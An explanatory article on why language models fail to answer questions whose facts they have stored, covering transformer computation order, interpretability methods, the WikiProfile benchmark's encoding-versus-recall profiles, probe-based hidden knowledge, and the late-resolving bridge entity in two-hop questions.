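# When a language model knows the answer but cannot reach it in time

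## How a language model schedules its work

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. Training on large amounts of writing leaves it with many facts, such as who performed a song or which city holds a monument. These facts are stored in the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the model has to retrieve them each time a question requires them. A model may answer a question incorrectly even though it supplies the necessary facts when someone asks for them separately. Such an error is called an access failure. One proposed explanation is that the needed information appears inside the network too late, at a stage of the computation or a word of the prompt where the remaining steps can no longer use it.

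In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) use the example of a model that completes "The performer of Imagine is" with "John Lennon" and "The spouse of John Lennon is" with "Yoko Ono", but completes "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" with some other name. The last prompt is a two-hop question, one that needs two facts in sequence. John Lennon is its bridge entity, the intermediate answer, which the prompt never names. For each of six open models, Biran and colleagues collected between 202 and 595 such failures, checking that the model got both single facts right. Because the model can recall both facts, a good explanation of these errors has to start with the order in which the network does its work.

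### From words to hidden states

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, which the model's layers revise in turn. The 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3 has 32 layers and the 70-billion version has 80. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. The hidden states form a grid, with tokens running from left to right and layers from bottom to top.

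A layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between tokens. At each position, it computes a weight for every position it may draw on and adds a weighted mixture of their contents. The MLP works on each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describes a rough division of labour in which attention mainly routes and combines information, while MLPs often transform it and retrieve facts.

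Both parts add to the hidden state and leave the old content in place. Write h(t, l) for the hidden state of token t at layer l. Leaving aside some rescaling steps,

h(t, l) = h(t, l−1) + a(t, l) + m(t, l)

where a(t, l) is the contribution of attention, computed from h(1, l−1) up to h(t, l−1), and m(t, l) is the contribution of the MLP, computed from h(t, l−1) + a(t, l). After the top layer, the model converts the hidden state of the last token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and takes the next token from these. In the two-hop prompt the last token is "is", so the hidden state there has to favour "Yoko" by the time the layers run out.

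The causal mask limits attention at token t to that token and the ones before it. It adds minus infinity to the attention score of every later token, and normalisation then turns these scores into weights of exactly zero. This suits a model that learns by predicting each token from earlier ones, because it could otherwise copy the next token instead of predicting it.

### What the order of computation rules out

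The hidden state of token t at layer l depends only on the hidden states of tokens up to t at layer l−1, so information never moves to a lower layer or an earlier token.

Layer 10 cannot use a result that first appears at layer 20 of the same pass. Suppose the network computes "John Lennon" at layer 20, in the column above "Imagine". Layers 21 and up can use the name, in that column or in the one above "is". But if the parameters that link Lennon to Yoko Ono are in layer 10, the network cannot apply them to the name in that pass, because layer 10 runs only once per pass, on states that do not yet contain the name.

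Because of the mask, the hidden states above "The spouse of the" are the same whether the prompt continues with "performer of Imagine" or "mayor of Paris". No layer at "spouse" can start looking up Yoko Ono, and the model can't combine "performer" with "Imagine" until the column above the last token of "Imagine".

A model can pass information from its deep layers to its shallow ones only by writing a token. As Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026) point out in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, that token re-enters at the bottom of the stack as input for the next step. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, and the shallow layers cannot access the rest of what the deep layers computed. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) observes that every layer has finished with the previous token before work on a new one starts, yet a shallow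 attention layer at the new token can read only what formed at its own depth.

*Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (Fan, Lavril and colleagues, 2020) compared ordinary transformers with a variant in which every layer could read a blend of all layers' states from earlier tokens. One task was to follow a program of 100 simple statements that set, changed and tested three variables. The ordinary transformer reached 33.7% accuracy, and doubling its depth from four layers to eight raised that to only 47.4%. The variant reached 99.1%. Tirosh and colleagues found a similar contrast when small networks had to track repeated reshufflings of five objects. An ordinary two-layer network did no better than chance on problems of 12 or more steps, even with eight times the training, while a two-layer network that received its own output probabilities as input solved the 12-step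 problems.

These experiments show that the restriction limits a model when a task has more sequential steps than the network has layers. They are less directly relevant to "Imagine", which needs two steps and has at least 32 layers available. Any shortage there probably concerns which layers can supply which facts.

### How a model recalls a single fact

The usual account of recall comes from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, by Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023). They studied prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should complete with "Apple", using about 1,200 correctly answered prompts for each of two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. On their account, MLPs in the early and middle layers add many attributes associated with Beats Music to the last token of the subject, whether or not they are relevant to the prompt. Information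 about the relation, here ownership, moves to the last token of the prompt. Attention in the upper layers then extracts the relevant attribute from the subject and moves it to the last token of the prompt, where it becomes the answer.

Much of the evidence came from disabling parts of the network. Blocking attention from the last token to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words in earlier layers lowered it by 35% to 45%. By the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 words decoded from the subject's last token were related to the subject. Cancelling early MLP updates cut that share by about 88%, while cancelling attention updates cut it by less than 30%. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, at least one attention update to the last token had the eventual answer as its top word. The same was true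 of MLP updates in 31.3% of prompts, so the roles of attention and MLP updates overlap.

On this account, when the prompt is "The spouse of John Lennon is", the early layers enrich "Lennon" and attention later picks out the spouse. In the two-hop prompt, the early layers instead enrich "Imagine" with information about a song. The model has to identify Lennon before it can enrich his name, and by then the pass has left the early layers. This is the simplest form of the timing hypothesis for two-hop questions.

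In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) took 2,000 correctly answered prompts for each of two models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They copied the subject's hidden state from one layer into all the layers above it to find the lowest layer from which the model still produced the right answer. On average this was between layers 4 and 5 in LLaMA and around layer 8 in Qwen, which fits early enrichment. But usually several layers, often with gaps between them, had to process the subject before the attribute was available. In about four cases out of five, an alternative set of layers could also produce the same fact, finishing on average around layer 14 in LLaMA and layer 18 in Qwen.

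If deeper layers can also supply a fact, as that second finding suggests, a bridge entity identified late is less of a handicap than the simple account implies. It is unclear how much this matters in practice, because Hochman and colleagues exposed the deeper routes by intervening in the network, and they allow that ordinary runs may never use them.

Not everything passes through the subject. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) examined facts whose correct value depends on a year given in the prompt. In four open models, the year shaped the hidden state of the subject, and the last token also drew on the year directly. These two routes run in parallel and their contributions add up. Most queries use both.

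### Reading and changing hidden states

Statements such as "the name appears at layer 20" rest on a few tools, each of which can mislead.

The logit lens takes a hidden state from the middle of the network and applies the conversion that normally happens only at the top, producing a ranked list of tokens. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the layer-20 state at "Tower", in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. The method takes little enough compute to run on every cell of the grid. However, it relies on middle layers storing information in the format the last layer uses, and often they do not. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that in GPT-Neo-2.7B the lens was biased toward certain words regardless of the input until the very end of the network, and that it worked badly on several other models. A word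 missing from the list may therefore still be present in the hidden state, in a form the lens cannot decode.

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) has the model put a hidden state into words. The researcher writes a second prompt that describes a few well-known entities (Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio, Samsung) and ends in a placeholder. The researcher then replaces the placeholder's hidden state with the one under study and lets the model continue. For the last token of "Alexander the Great", the descriptions changed across successive layers from Great Britain to the Great Depression and then to Alexander. The method can read early layers where the logit lens mostly fails.

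The weakness of transplanting a hidden state is that the remaining layers continue to process it. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that these layers can add information the state did not contain. A state that holds only "Imagine" might therefore be decoded as a song by John Lennon. Failing to decode a piece of information is also weak evidence that the state lacks it. Hochman and colleagues could recover the subject's full name along only 12.9% of the main computation paths in LLaMA and 9.1% in Qwen, even though the models answered those prompts correctly.

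Activation patching replaces a hidden state with one from another run, layer or prompt, and records what happens to the output. Lincroft and colleagues copy the state at "Tower" into the same layer of a prompt about the Colosseum, and the answer changes from Rome to Paris. The copied state was enough to produce the answer in that setting, even though the logit lens had ranked "Paris" only third. Patching does not show how the state encodes the information. Nor does an unchanged output prove that a state was unused, since other routes may carry the same content. Researchers can also deliberately break the dependency rule by copying a state from a later layer into an earlier layer of the same prompt. Biran and colleagues call this back-patching, and with the best choice of layers it corrected up to 66% of the two-hop failures in one of their models.

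The logit lens and Patchscopes show what someone can decode from a hidden state, but the model may not use that information. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured this difference in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They used a probe, a simple classifier that reads truth or falsehood off a hidden state, and broke the hidden states into component features. Removing features that weighed heavily in the probe and also affected the model's output changed 13% to 27% of its True/False answers, depending on how many the team removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the reverse in image models that count objects, where patching some middle-layer states changed the answer although probes recovered little from them. Finding "John Lennon" in a hidden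 state therefore doesn't show whether any later layer used it.

### Three causes of a wrong answer

A model that misses the two-hop question may lack one of the facts. If so, no rewording of the question or rearrangement of hidden states should produce "Yoko Ono" except by luck. This is unlikely if the model answers both single questions correctly, because it has then encoded each fact, meaning that it can reproduce the fact in at least one setting close to its training text. Failing a single question is weaker evidence that the fact is missing, since the model might have answered correctly with another prompt. Showing that a model lacks a fact therefore takes more careful testing.

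The model may instead fail to retrieve a fact it has stored. Its parameters link John Lennon to Yoko Ono, but nothing in this forward pass activates the link at any layer. The model may never identify the bridge entity, or the cue in the prompt may differ from those that accompanied the fact in training. Moving the computation to an earlier layer would not help, because the cue would still be missing.

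In a timing failure, the model gets the information it needs, but too late or in the wrong place to use it. It may identify "John Lennon" only after the layers that could have used the name to find "Yoko Ono". Or a clue may come after the token that needed it, where the causal mask prevents that token's hidden states from using it. An investigator would expect to find the bridge entity, here "John Lennon", in the hidden states of failed runs, and would expect the model to answer correctly once the name is inserted at a lower layer or the model writes it out before continuing.

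Asking the model questions can often distinguish a missing fact from the other two cases. Telling those two apart usually requires an intervention, and even then its success can have more than one explanation. Back-patching, for example, moves a hidden state to an earlier layer, but this also sends the state through some layers a second time. If the model then answers correctly, that is good evidence that the network could have reached the fact, but weaker evidence that lateness caused the original error.

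## Telling a missing fact from an inaccessible one

Suppose someone asks a model which famous band made its debut at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester, and the model does not name Oasis. A benchmark that only counts right and wrong answers cannot show whether the model never stored the fact or failed to retrieve it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases by testing each fact several times, sometimes inside a passage that the model probably saw in training and sometimes as a question on its own.

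Their method needs only the model's outputs, so it also works on commercial models whose parameters are secret. It can detect an access failure, but outputs alone can't show whether timing caused it.

### Definitions and profiles

Calderon and colleagues treat a fact as a proposition that links two entities in the order a source text names them. An article about Oasis, for example, names the band first and then the club where they played their first gig. A direct question, such as "Where did Oasis play their first gig?", gives the earlier entity and asks for the later one. A reverse question gives the club and asks for the band.

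The model answers each question eight times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and a second model grades the responses. The grade of a question q is

g(q) = correct / (correct + incorrect)

The grade calculation excludes responses that are too general to judge or do not attempt an answer. For example, a question with three correct responses, one incorrect and four excluded has a grade of 0.75.

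A model encodes a fact if g(q) exceeds 0.5 on at least one of two tasks that imitate its training text. Both tasks show the model the source passage up to the point where the later entity would appear. In the completion task, the model continues the unfinished sentence. The contextual task replaces that sentence with a direct question, because models trained to answer questions may continue a passage reasonably without stating the fact.

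A model knows a fact if g(q) exceeds 0.5 on all four questions asked without the passage. Two of the questions are direct and two are reverse, and each pair has one question worded close to the source and one in everyday language.

Calderon and colleagues test knowledge with and without "thinking", their word for any text a model generates before its answer, such as a chain of thought requested in the prompt or the built-in reasoning of newer models. They test encoding only without thinking, because a model that reasons at length might work out a fact it never stored.

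The tests sort facts into five profiles, including these four. In an encoding failure, the model cannot complete the passage about Oasis with "the Boardwalk" and misses at least one of the four questions, even with thinking. In a recall failure, it completes the passage but misses at least one question, even with thinking. In direct recall, it completes the passage and answers all four questions without thinking. In recall with thinking, it completes the passage but needs thinking to answer all four questions correctly.

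The remaining profile is inference without encoding, where the model cannot complete the passage but answers the questions after thinking. It might reason that Oasis formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played. A model could also fail the encoding tasks and still answer all four questions without thinking, but this happened for fewer than 0.5% of facts in every model, and Calderon and colleagues attribute it to noise.

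The label "recall failure" is broad enough to cover both a model that names the club but not the band and a model that misses all four questions.

### The WikiProfile benchmark

The benchmark, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions each: the two encoding tasks, the four knowledge questions and a multiple-choice version of each of those four. One fact comes from the article on the Scottish band Love and Money, which three former members of Friends Again formed with the bassist Bobby Paterson. The text in the completion task stops at the word "bassist". The direct question is which bassist formed Love and Money with those three musicians, and the reverse question is which band Paterson formed with them.

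Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the facts from 10,000 page introductions and wrote the questions. The pipeline discarded a fact if a web search showed that any of its open questions was unclear or had several right answers. Calderon and colleagues then reviewed by hand the 237 facts for which each of four strong models had failed at least one question, and removed 43. They found three errors in another 50 facts where three of the four models had been wrong. Such errors bias the results toward recall failure, because one flawed question out of four is enough to make a known fact count as a recall failure.

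They ran 13 models from Google and OpenAI, which produced about 4.5 million responses. Gemini 2.5 Pro also graded the responses. A grader based on GPT-5 agreed with it on 98.2% of a sample of 4,160 responses.

### Results

The table gives the percentage of facts in each profile for five of the 13 models.

| Profile | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
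| Direct recall | 72.2 | 61.6 | 56.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 17.9 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Recall failure | 10.9 | 12.2 | 17.6 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Encoding failure | 1.6 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 23.1 | 85.2 |
| Inference without encoding | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 encoded 95%. Calderon and colleagues report the share these models encoded but could not recall directly as 25–33% in one passage and 26–34% in another. The second range, which Calderon and Yona (2026) also use in a summary published under the same title, matches the profiles, where recall with thinking and recall failure add up to 25.8% for Gemini 3 Pro and 33.7% for GPT-5. With thinking, the share encoded but not recalled fell to 10.9% and 12.2%, respectively. The newer GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5 on both encoding and recall, so these ranges do not describe every strong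 model in the study.

In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts they encoded but could not recall directly. The profiles imply 64% for GPT-5 and 58% for Gemini 3 Pro. Models that were only prompted to reason step by step gained less, about 34% for GPT-4.1 and 21% for Gemma 3 27B.

Calderon and colleagues also compared facts from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. The gap was 5 points for encoding and 21.3 points for recall. Thinking narrowed the recall gap to 12.5 points.

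The direction of the question also affected recall. Without thinking, GPT-5 answered both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it encoded and both reverse questions for 74%. Thinking cut this 9-point gap to 2. Every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on reverse questions when it had to produce the answer. In multiple choice, nine models did better on the reverse questions and the other four did about equally well in both directions. However, picking a name from four options is weaker evidence that a model has stored the fact than producing the name.

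In the Gemma 3 family, access improved with every increase in model size, measured by the share of encoded facts that the model recalled directly. That share was 6% in the smallest of the four models, which has 1 billion parameters, then 24%, 37% and 47% in the largest, which has 27 billion. Calderon and colleagues conclude from the same family that scale increases what a model stores but does not necessarily improve its access. Encoding failures fell from 85% to 23% of facts, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. But a fact can only become a recall failure once the model has encoded it, so recall failures were almost bound to rise as the models encoded more facts.

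### How much of the gap comes from the scoring rule

A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes at least one of two tasks, and as knowing it only if it answers all four questions correctly. These rules produce a gap even when all six tests are equally hard. Suppose a model passes each test with probability 0.9, independently of the others. It would appear to encode 99% of facts (1 − 0.1² = 0.99) and know about 66% (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). GPT-5 scored 95% and 62%, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 98% and 72%.

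Calderon and colleagues chose the asymmetry deliberately. Reproducing a fact once, in any suitable context, is evidence that the model stored it, while robust knowledge should survive a change of wording or direction. These definitions are reasonable, but they mean that the gap between the two percentages does not measure how much harder it is to answer a question than to complete a passage.

A model's results on questions about the same fact are not independent, and if it always passed or failed all of them together, the rule would add nothing. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of encoded facts and both reverse questions for 74%. If the two directions were independent, it would have passed all four questions for 61% of facts, and it actually did so for about 65%. So a fact's result in one direction only weakly predicts its result in the other. If Calderon and colleagues had asked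 only direct questions, GPT-5 would have failed on 17% of the facts it encoded, rather than 35%.

The 17% is the more conservative estimate of failed access. The direct questions ask for the same entity as the encoding tasks, so the main difference is that they omit the passage. The pass criteria still differ, however, because the model has to pass both direct tests but only one of the two encoding tests.

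The popularity result is also hard to interpret. If the tests were independent, encoding rates of 99.5% and 94.5% would correspond to all-four rates of about 74% and 34%, a wider gap than the one observed. The scoring rule alone can therefore make rarity seem to damage recall more than storage. The result also depends on whether failure rates are compared by difference or by ratio. Gemini 3 Pro failed to encode rare facts eleven times as often as popular ones (5.5% against 0.5%), but its failure rate for recalling encoded facts was only 2.4 times as high when they were rare (36.7% against 15.4%). Still, the model had encoded most of the rare facts it did not know.

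In one check, Calderon and colleagues repeated the analysis with five other thresholds in place of 0.5. Even at 0.99, the strongest models still encoded nearly every fact, meaning that on at least one training-like task they gave no wrong answer among their gradable responses. This is a good response to the concern that "at least one" is too lenient, but not to the concern that "all four" is too strict, since a higher threshold makes that criterion harder to meet.

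They also resampled the responses and found that with eight per question, the share of facts passing any one task was stable to within about half a percentage point. The share can be stable even if individual facts near the threshold pass or fail by luck. A model that answers a question correctly 60% of the time gets at least five of eight responses right in only 59% of runs. It would pass all of a set of four such questions about 12% of the time, but at least one of two such encoding tasks 84% of the time. How much this inflates the gap depends on how many questions fall near the threshold.

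Across 104 statistical tests, success did not differ significantly between questions close to the source's wording and those in everyday language. Even with equal success rates, a model could get different facts right under each wording, and requiring correct answers under both would then lower its score.

Comparisons that apply the same rule to both conditions avoid most of these problems. Calderon and colleagues use equal numbers of direct and reverse questions with the same threshold, and models still did worse on reverse questions when the comparison included facts they had not encoded. The tests with and without thinking also use the same four questions. Thinking adds nothing to the model's parameters, so if a model fails on a fact without thinking but succeeds with it, the model must have been able to retrieve the fact or derive it from what it had stored. Some facts will cross the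 threshold by chance on a second attempt, and some will fall below it. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that adding up the profiles slightly overstates what a model knows with thinking, because it ignores facts on which thinking makes the model do worse.

### Whether the passage gives the answer away

A different objection to the encoding tasks is that the passage may help a model guess the answer. The passages have a median length of 100 words, and one about a Manchester band narrows down where the band might have first played. A model could then guess the Boardwalk without having stored the fact, and the benchmark would count a missing fact as a recall failure. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Tip of the Tongue* that a correct answer after a cue does not by itself show that the model encoded the fact, even when the cue is only the first token of the answer.

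Calderon and colleagues tried to keep guessable answers out of the benchmark. Their instructions rule out "South Africa" as the completion of a sentence that places an airline in Johannesburg, and "Iran" where the passage has just given a strait's name in Persian. They allow Vincent Price as the horror actor who speaks on Michael Jackson's "Thriller", because the name can't be guessed from general knowledge. Of 33,709 candidate answers, 12,031 passed the checks for uniqueness and difficulty.

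These filters have limits. The same instructions require the passage to point to a single correct answer, which favors informative passages even though the filters are meant to exclude revealing ones. Also, a large model judged what counted as guessable, and it had probably learned most of the answers.

With the same passages, Gemma 3 1B reached the encoding threshold for only 14% of the facts, and the 4-billion-parameter version for 43%. Fluency alone is clearly not enough to guess most of the answers from the passages. Larger models guess better, though, so these results do not establish how often GPT-5 succeeded by guessing. Running the encoding tasks on facts that postdate a model's training data would measure this directly.

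The evidence also has a gap because no one outside the companies can inspect these models' training data. *LUMOS* (2026) criticizes research on model knowledge in general for rarely checking its conclusions against the training data. Calderon and colleagues chose Wikipedia because developers very likely train on it, but they only infer from this that the training data included each fact.

The objection does not apply equally to all the facts that count as encoded but not directly recalled. For GPT-5, 21.5% of facts fall under recall with thinking. The model eventually answered all four questions about these facts, in both directions, without a passage, so a lucky guess from the passage cannot explain its success. Storage is more doubtful for the 12.2% of facts that GPT-5 never recalled, because the main evidence for it is the encoding task itself. The corresponding figures for Gemini 3 Pro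 are 14.9% and 10.9%.

A model might also have derived the recovered facts by reasoning from other facts. Calderon and colleagues argue that this is not the main explanation, because thinking helped far less when the model had not encoded the fact. In the models trained to think, it recovered under 20% of such facts. For the strongest models, this comparison rests on very few facts. Gemini 3 Pro failed the encoding tasks on only about 40, and thinking recovered roughly six of them. GPT-5-mini provides better evidence because it had not encoded some 360 facts. Thinking recovered about 19% of these, compared with 52% of the facts that it had encoded but could not recall directly.

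### Measuring knowledge inside the network

Instead of asking a model to produce an answer, researchers can test whether it ranks right answers above wrong ones. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge this way. They take a question and a set of plausible answers, some correct and some not, and use information from the model to give each answer a score S. The model's knowledge of the question is then

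K = (pairs in which S(correct) > S(incorrect)) / (all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer)

The full definition averages K over different wordings of a question, but the experiment used one wording per question. A stricter measure, K*, equals 1 if the model ranks every pair correctly and 0 otherwise.

The value of K depends on where the scores come from. External scores use only the probabilities the model assigns to its outputs. Gekhman and colleagues tried three: the probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for the answer's length, and the probability that the model calls the answer correct when given both the question and the answer. Their internal score came from a probe they trained to predict correctness from the model's hidden state after it has processed the question and a candidate answer. If the internal score gives a higher K than every external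 score, they say the model has hidden knowledge.

In one of their examples, Gemma 2 9B had to name the maker of the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. The candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which gives eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The probability of generating each answer ranked three of the eight pairs correctly. The model's own judgments of the answers ranked five correctly, and the probe ranked all eight.

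The study tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it had not come up. The probe gave a higher K than any external score for all three models and all four kinds of question. The relative gap averaged 40% and ranged from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma.

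In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never generated it in 1,000 attempts. Calderon and colleagues would not count such a fact as encoded on this evidence, because their criterion requires the model to produce the answer itself, at least when given the source passage. They suggest that much hidden knowledge may be facts the model could produce in the right context. The Llama result partly fits this suggestion, since asking the model to judge each answer closed much of the gap left by its generation probabilities. The definition of hidden knowledge requires the probe to beat every possible external score, but only three were tested.

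The practical gain from the probe was modest. The models' default answers were correct 21.2% of the time, and choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised this to 23.7%. A perfect judge choosing from the same samples would have reached 44.3%. When the correct answer was always among the candidates, choosing by probe score was correct 32.0% of the time.

### What the probe may have learned

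Some of the probe's advantage over the external scores could come from its training rather than from the model's knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on 2,000 questions, each with one answer labelled correct and one labelled incorrect, while the external scores had no such training. The probe may have learned, for instance, which kinds of answer tend to be right.

The researchers used different questions for training and testing, and chose relations whose answers are hard to guess. They also trained the probe only on questions that the model had answered correctly by default. Otherwise the correct examples would come mostly from questions the model knew and the incorrect ones from questions it did not, and the probe could succeed by detecting whether the model recognised the question. Ranking answers within a single question also guards against this, because a signal of how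 hard the question is cannot separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

The precautions leave some room for doubt. The filtering that Gekhman and colleagues describe still allows the same record label or manufacturer to be a correct answer in both sets, so the probe might learn that certain names are often right. This can't be the whole explanation, because the gap also appeared for spouses, where answers seldom repeat. The probe could also learn to recognise the form of the dataset's answers, because the correct training examples were default answers that matched the dataset's, while the incorrect ones were sampled with high randomness. When the model had not produced the correct answer, the researchers inserted it in that same form.

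In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) show that this kind of shortcut can matter. They asked models to write logical conclusions and found that a classifier using ten visible features of the text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as probes on hidden states. The models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot. Short names offer fewer such clues, but the same control would be worth running on the Inside-Out data, using a classifier given only the question and the candidate answer.

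Villuri and colleagues also found that much apparently hidden knowledge was present in a model's output probabilities. A small 0.6-billion-parameter model answered "yes" all 1,200 times it was asked whether a conclusion followed from its premises, although half of the conclusions did not. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The difference between the model's own scores for "yes" and "no" also separated them, with a score of 0.89, but the model was so biased towards "yes" that its "yes" score was always higher. Moving the cut-off for answering "yes" raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%.

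A constant bias like this cannot explain the Inside-Out gap, because adding the same amount to every candidate's score does not change their order. But it is a reason to compare a probe's success with the model's output scores, as Gekhman and colleagues did, and not just with its final answers.

It is also unclear how much of the knowledge a probe reads is specific to the model being studied. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from a question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. Probes on a different model's hidden states often did about as well as probes on the model's own, largely because the models tended to succeed and fail on the same questions. Where two models differed, the model's own hidden states had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none on mathematics. This result does not transfer directly to Gekhman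 and colleagues' probe, which ranked answers to the same question. Training that probe on a second model's hidden states would test whether the result holds there too. If it ranked the answers equally well, the 40% gap would be weaker evidence about what the first model had stored.

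## Two-hop questions and the intermediate answer that comes too late

In June 2024, Biran and colleagues set out the timing explanation for two-hop failures. They tested six models: LLaMA 2 (7 and 13 billion parameters), LLaMA 3 (8 and 70 billion), and Pythia (6.9 and 12 billion). The percentages below describe models of that period, which are now historical. Researchers were still testing the explanation in November 2026.

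### From "Imagine" to "Yoko Ono"

On this account, a model completes "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" in three stages. In the early layers, the column above "Imagine" comes to represent John Lennon. In the middle layers, attention carries information about him to the final token, "is". In the later layers, the network looks up his spouse at that token, which comes to represent Yoko Ono.

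To find the bridge entity, Biran and colleagues applied Patchscopes to the hidden state at "Imagine" in each layer. They inserted each state into every layer of the second prompt in turn, generating three continuations each time. If any continuation named Lennon, they counted the bridge as decoded from the source layer. This lenient rule found the bridge in 41% to 78% of questions, depending on the model and on whether it had answered correctly. The same test at the final token, "is", found the answer in 71% to 86% of the questions the models got right. For those questions, the bridge appeared at a lower layer, on average, than the answer. This held in all six models, though the gap in LLaMA 3 70B was under four layers out of 80.

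To test the middle stage, they blocked attention from "is" to "Imagine" across seven neighbouring layers at a time and checked whether the output changed. They also looked for Lennon at the final token, in its hidden states and in the updates that attention and MLPs made to it. At least one of these tests detected a transfer in 71% to 97% of questions.

In three of the six models, Patchscopes decoded the answer at the final token earlier, on average, than the bridge, which fits the account less well. In LLaMA 3 70B, the average layer was 30.7 for the answer and 35.2 for the bridge. The two averages cover different questions, because each includes only successful decodings. Still, "Yoko Ono" may appear at the final token without a readable "John Lennon" appearing there first. For example, part of the second lookup could happen in the layers above "Imagine".

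The order does not always hold in longer questions either. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied Patchscopes to correctly answered questions with up to four hops. In Llama 3 8B, two-hop questions followed the expected order, with the bridge entity decodable from layer 4.6 on average and the answer from layer 10.1. With four hops, the final answer was decodable at layer 4.2, before the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. Liu and colleagues suggest that the last words of a question can trigger likely answers before the network has worked through the intermediate steps.

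### A set of questions where only the combination fails

Biran and colleagues built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They chose well-documented entities as bridges, joined two facts through each one, and turned the pairs into sentences with hand-written templates.

A model can sometimes answer such a question without combining the two facts. It may name a famous person who fits the last relation, or a person it associates with the song. Biran and colleagues therefore gave each model two incomplete versions of every question: "The spouse of the performer is", which omits the song, and "The spouse of Imagine is", which omits the first relation. If the model answered "Yoko Ono" to either, they dropped the question for that model. Between 70,334 and 74,056 questions remained for each model.

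They drew two groups from the remainder. The failure group contains errors like the "Imagine" example, where the model got both facts right separately but answered the combined question incorrectly. In the comparison group, the model answered both the combined question and the first hop correctly.

The two groups contain different questions. Biran and colleagues limited each type of bridge entity to 50 questions in the failure group and 100 in the comparison group, but did not match the questions one to one. A difference in layers between the groups could therefore come from differences in subject matter.

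### Whether the bridge is late when the model fails

If lateness causes the failures, the bridge should appear at higher layers in the failure group. The table gives the average layer at which Patchscopes first decoded the bridge at the last token of the first hop ("Imagine" in the example). It also gives the average layer at which any of the tests first detected information moving to the final token.

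| Model (number of layers) | Bridge, right answers | Bridge, wrong answers | Transfer, right answers | Transfer, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | 8.9 | 9.1 | 12.8 | 8.1 |
| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | 7.7 | 7.4 | 15.5 | 17.0 |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32) | 8.9 | 11.9 | 10.2 | 7.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | 27.1 | 29.2 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 | 4.9 | 11.9 | 8.1 |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 | 6.3 | 11.2 | 9.3 |

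LLaMA 3 8B fits the prediction best, with the bridge appearing three layers later when the model fails. The delay is smaller in LLaMA 3 70B and Pythia 12B, and there is almost none in LLaMA 2 7B. Biran and colleagues describe the bridge as generally resolving later in failures, but in two of their six models, LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, it appeared slightly earlier. A late bridge may explain some errors in some models, but these averages do not support it as the usual cause of two-hop failure.

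Even the three-layer delay is uncertain. Biran and colleagues give no margins of error for the averages, which leave out every question whose bridge Patchscopes never found. In LLaMA 3 8B, those were more than half of the questions in each group. The measurement also depends heavily on the questions or the details of decoding. For two-hop questions that the same model answered correctly, Liu and colleagues first decoded the bridge at layer 4.6, while Biran and colleagues found it at layer 8.9, a difference larger than the delay.

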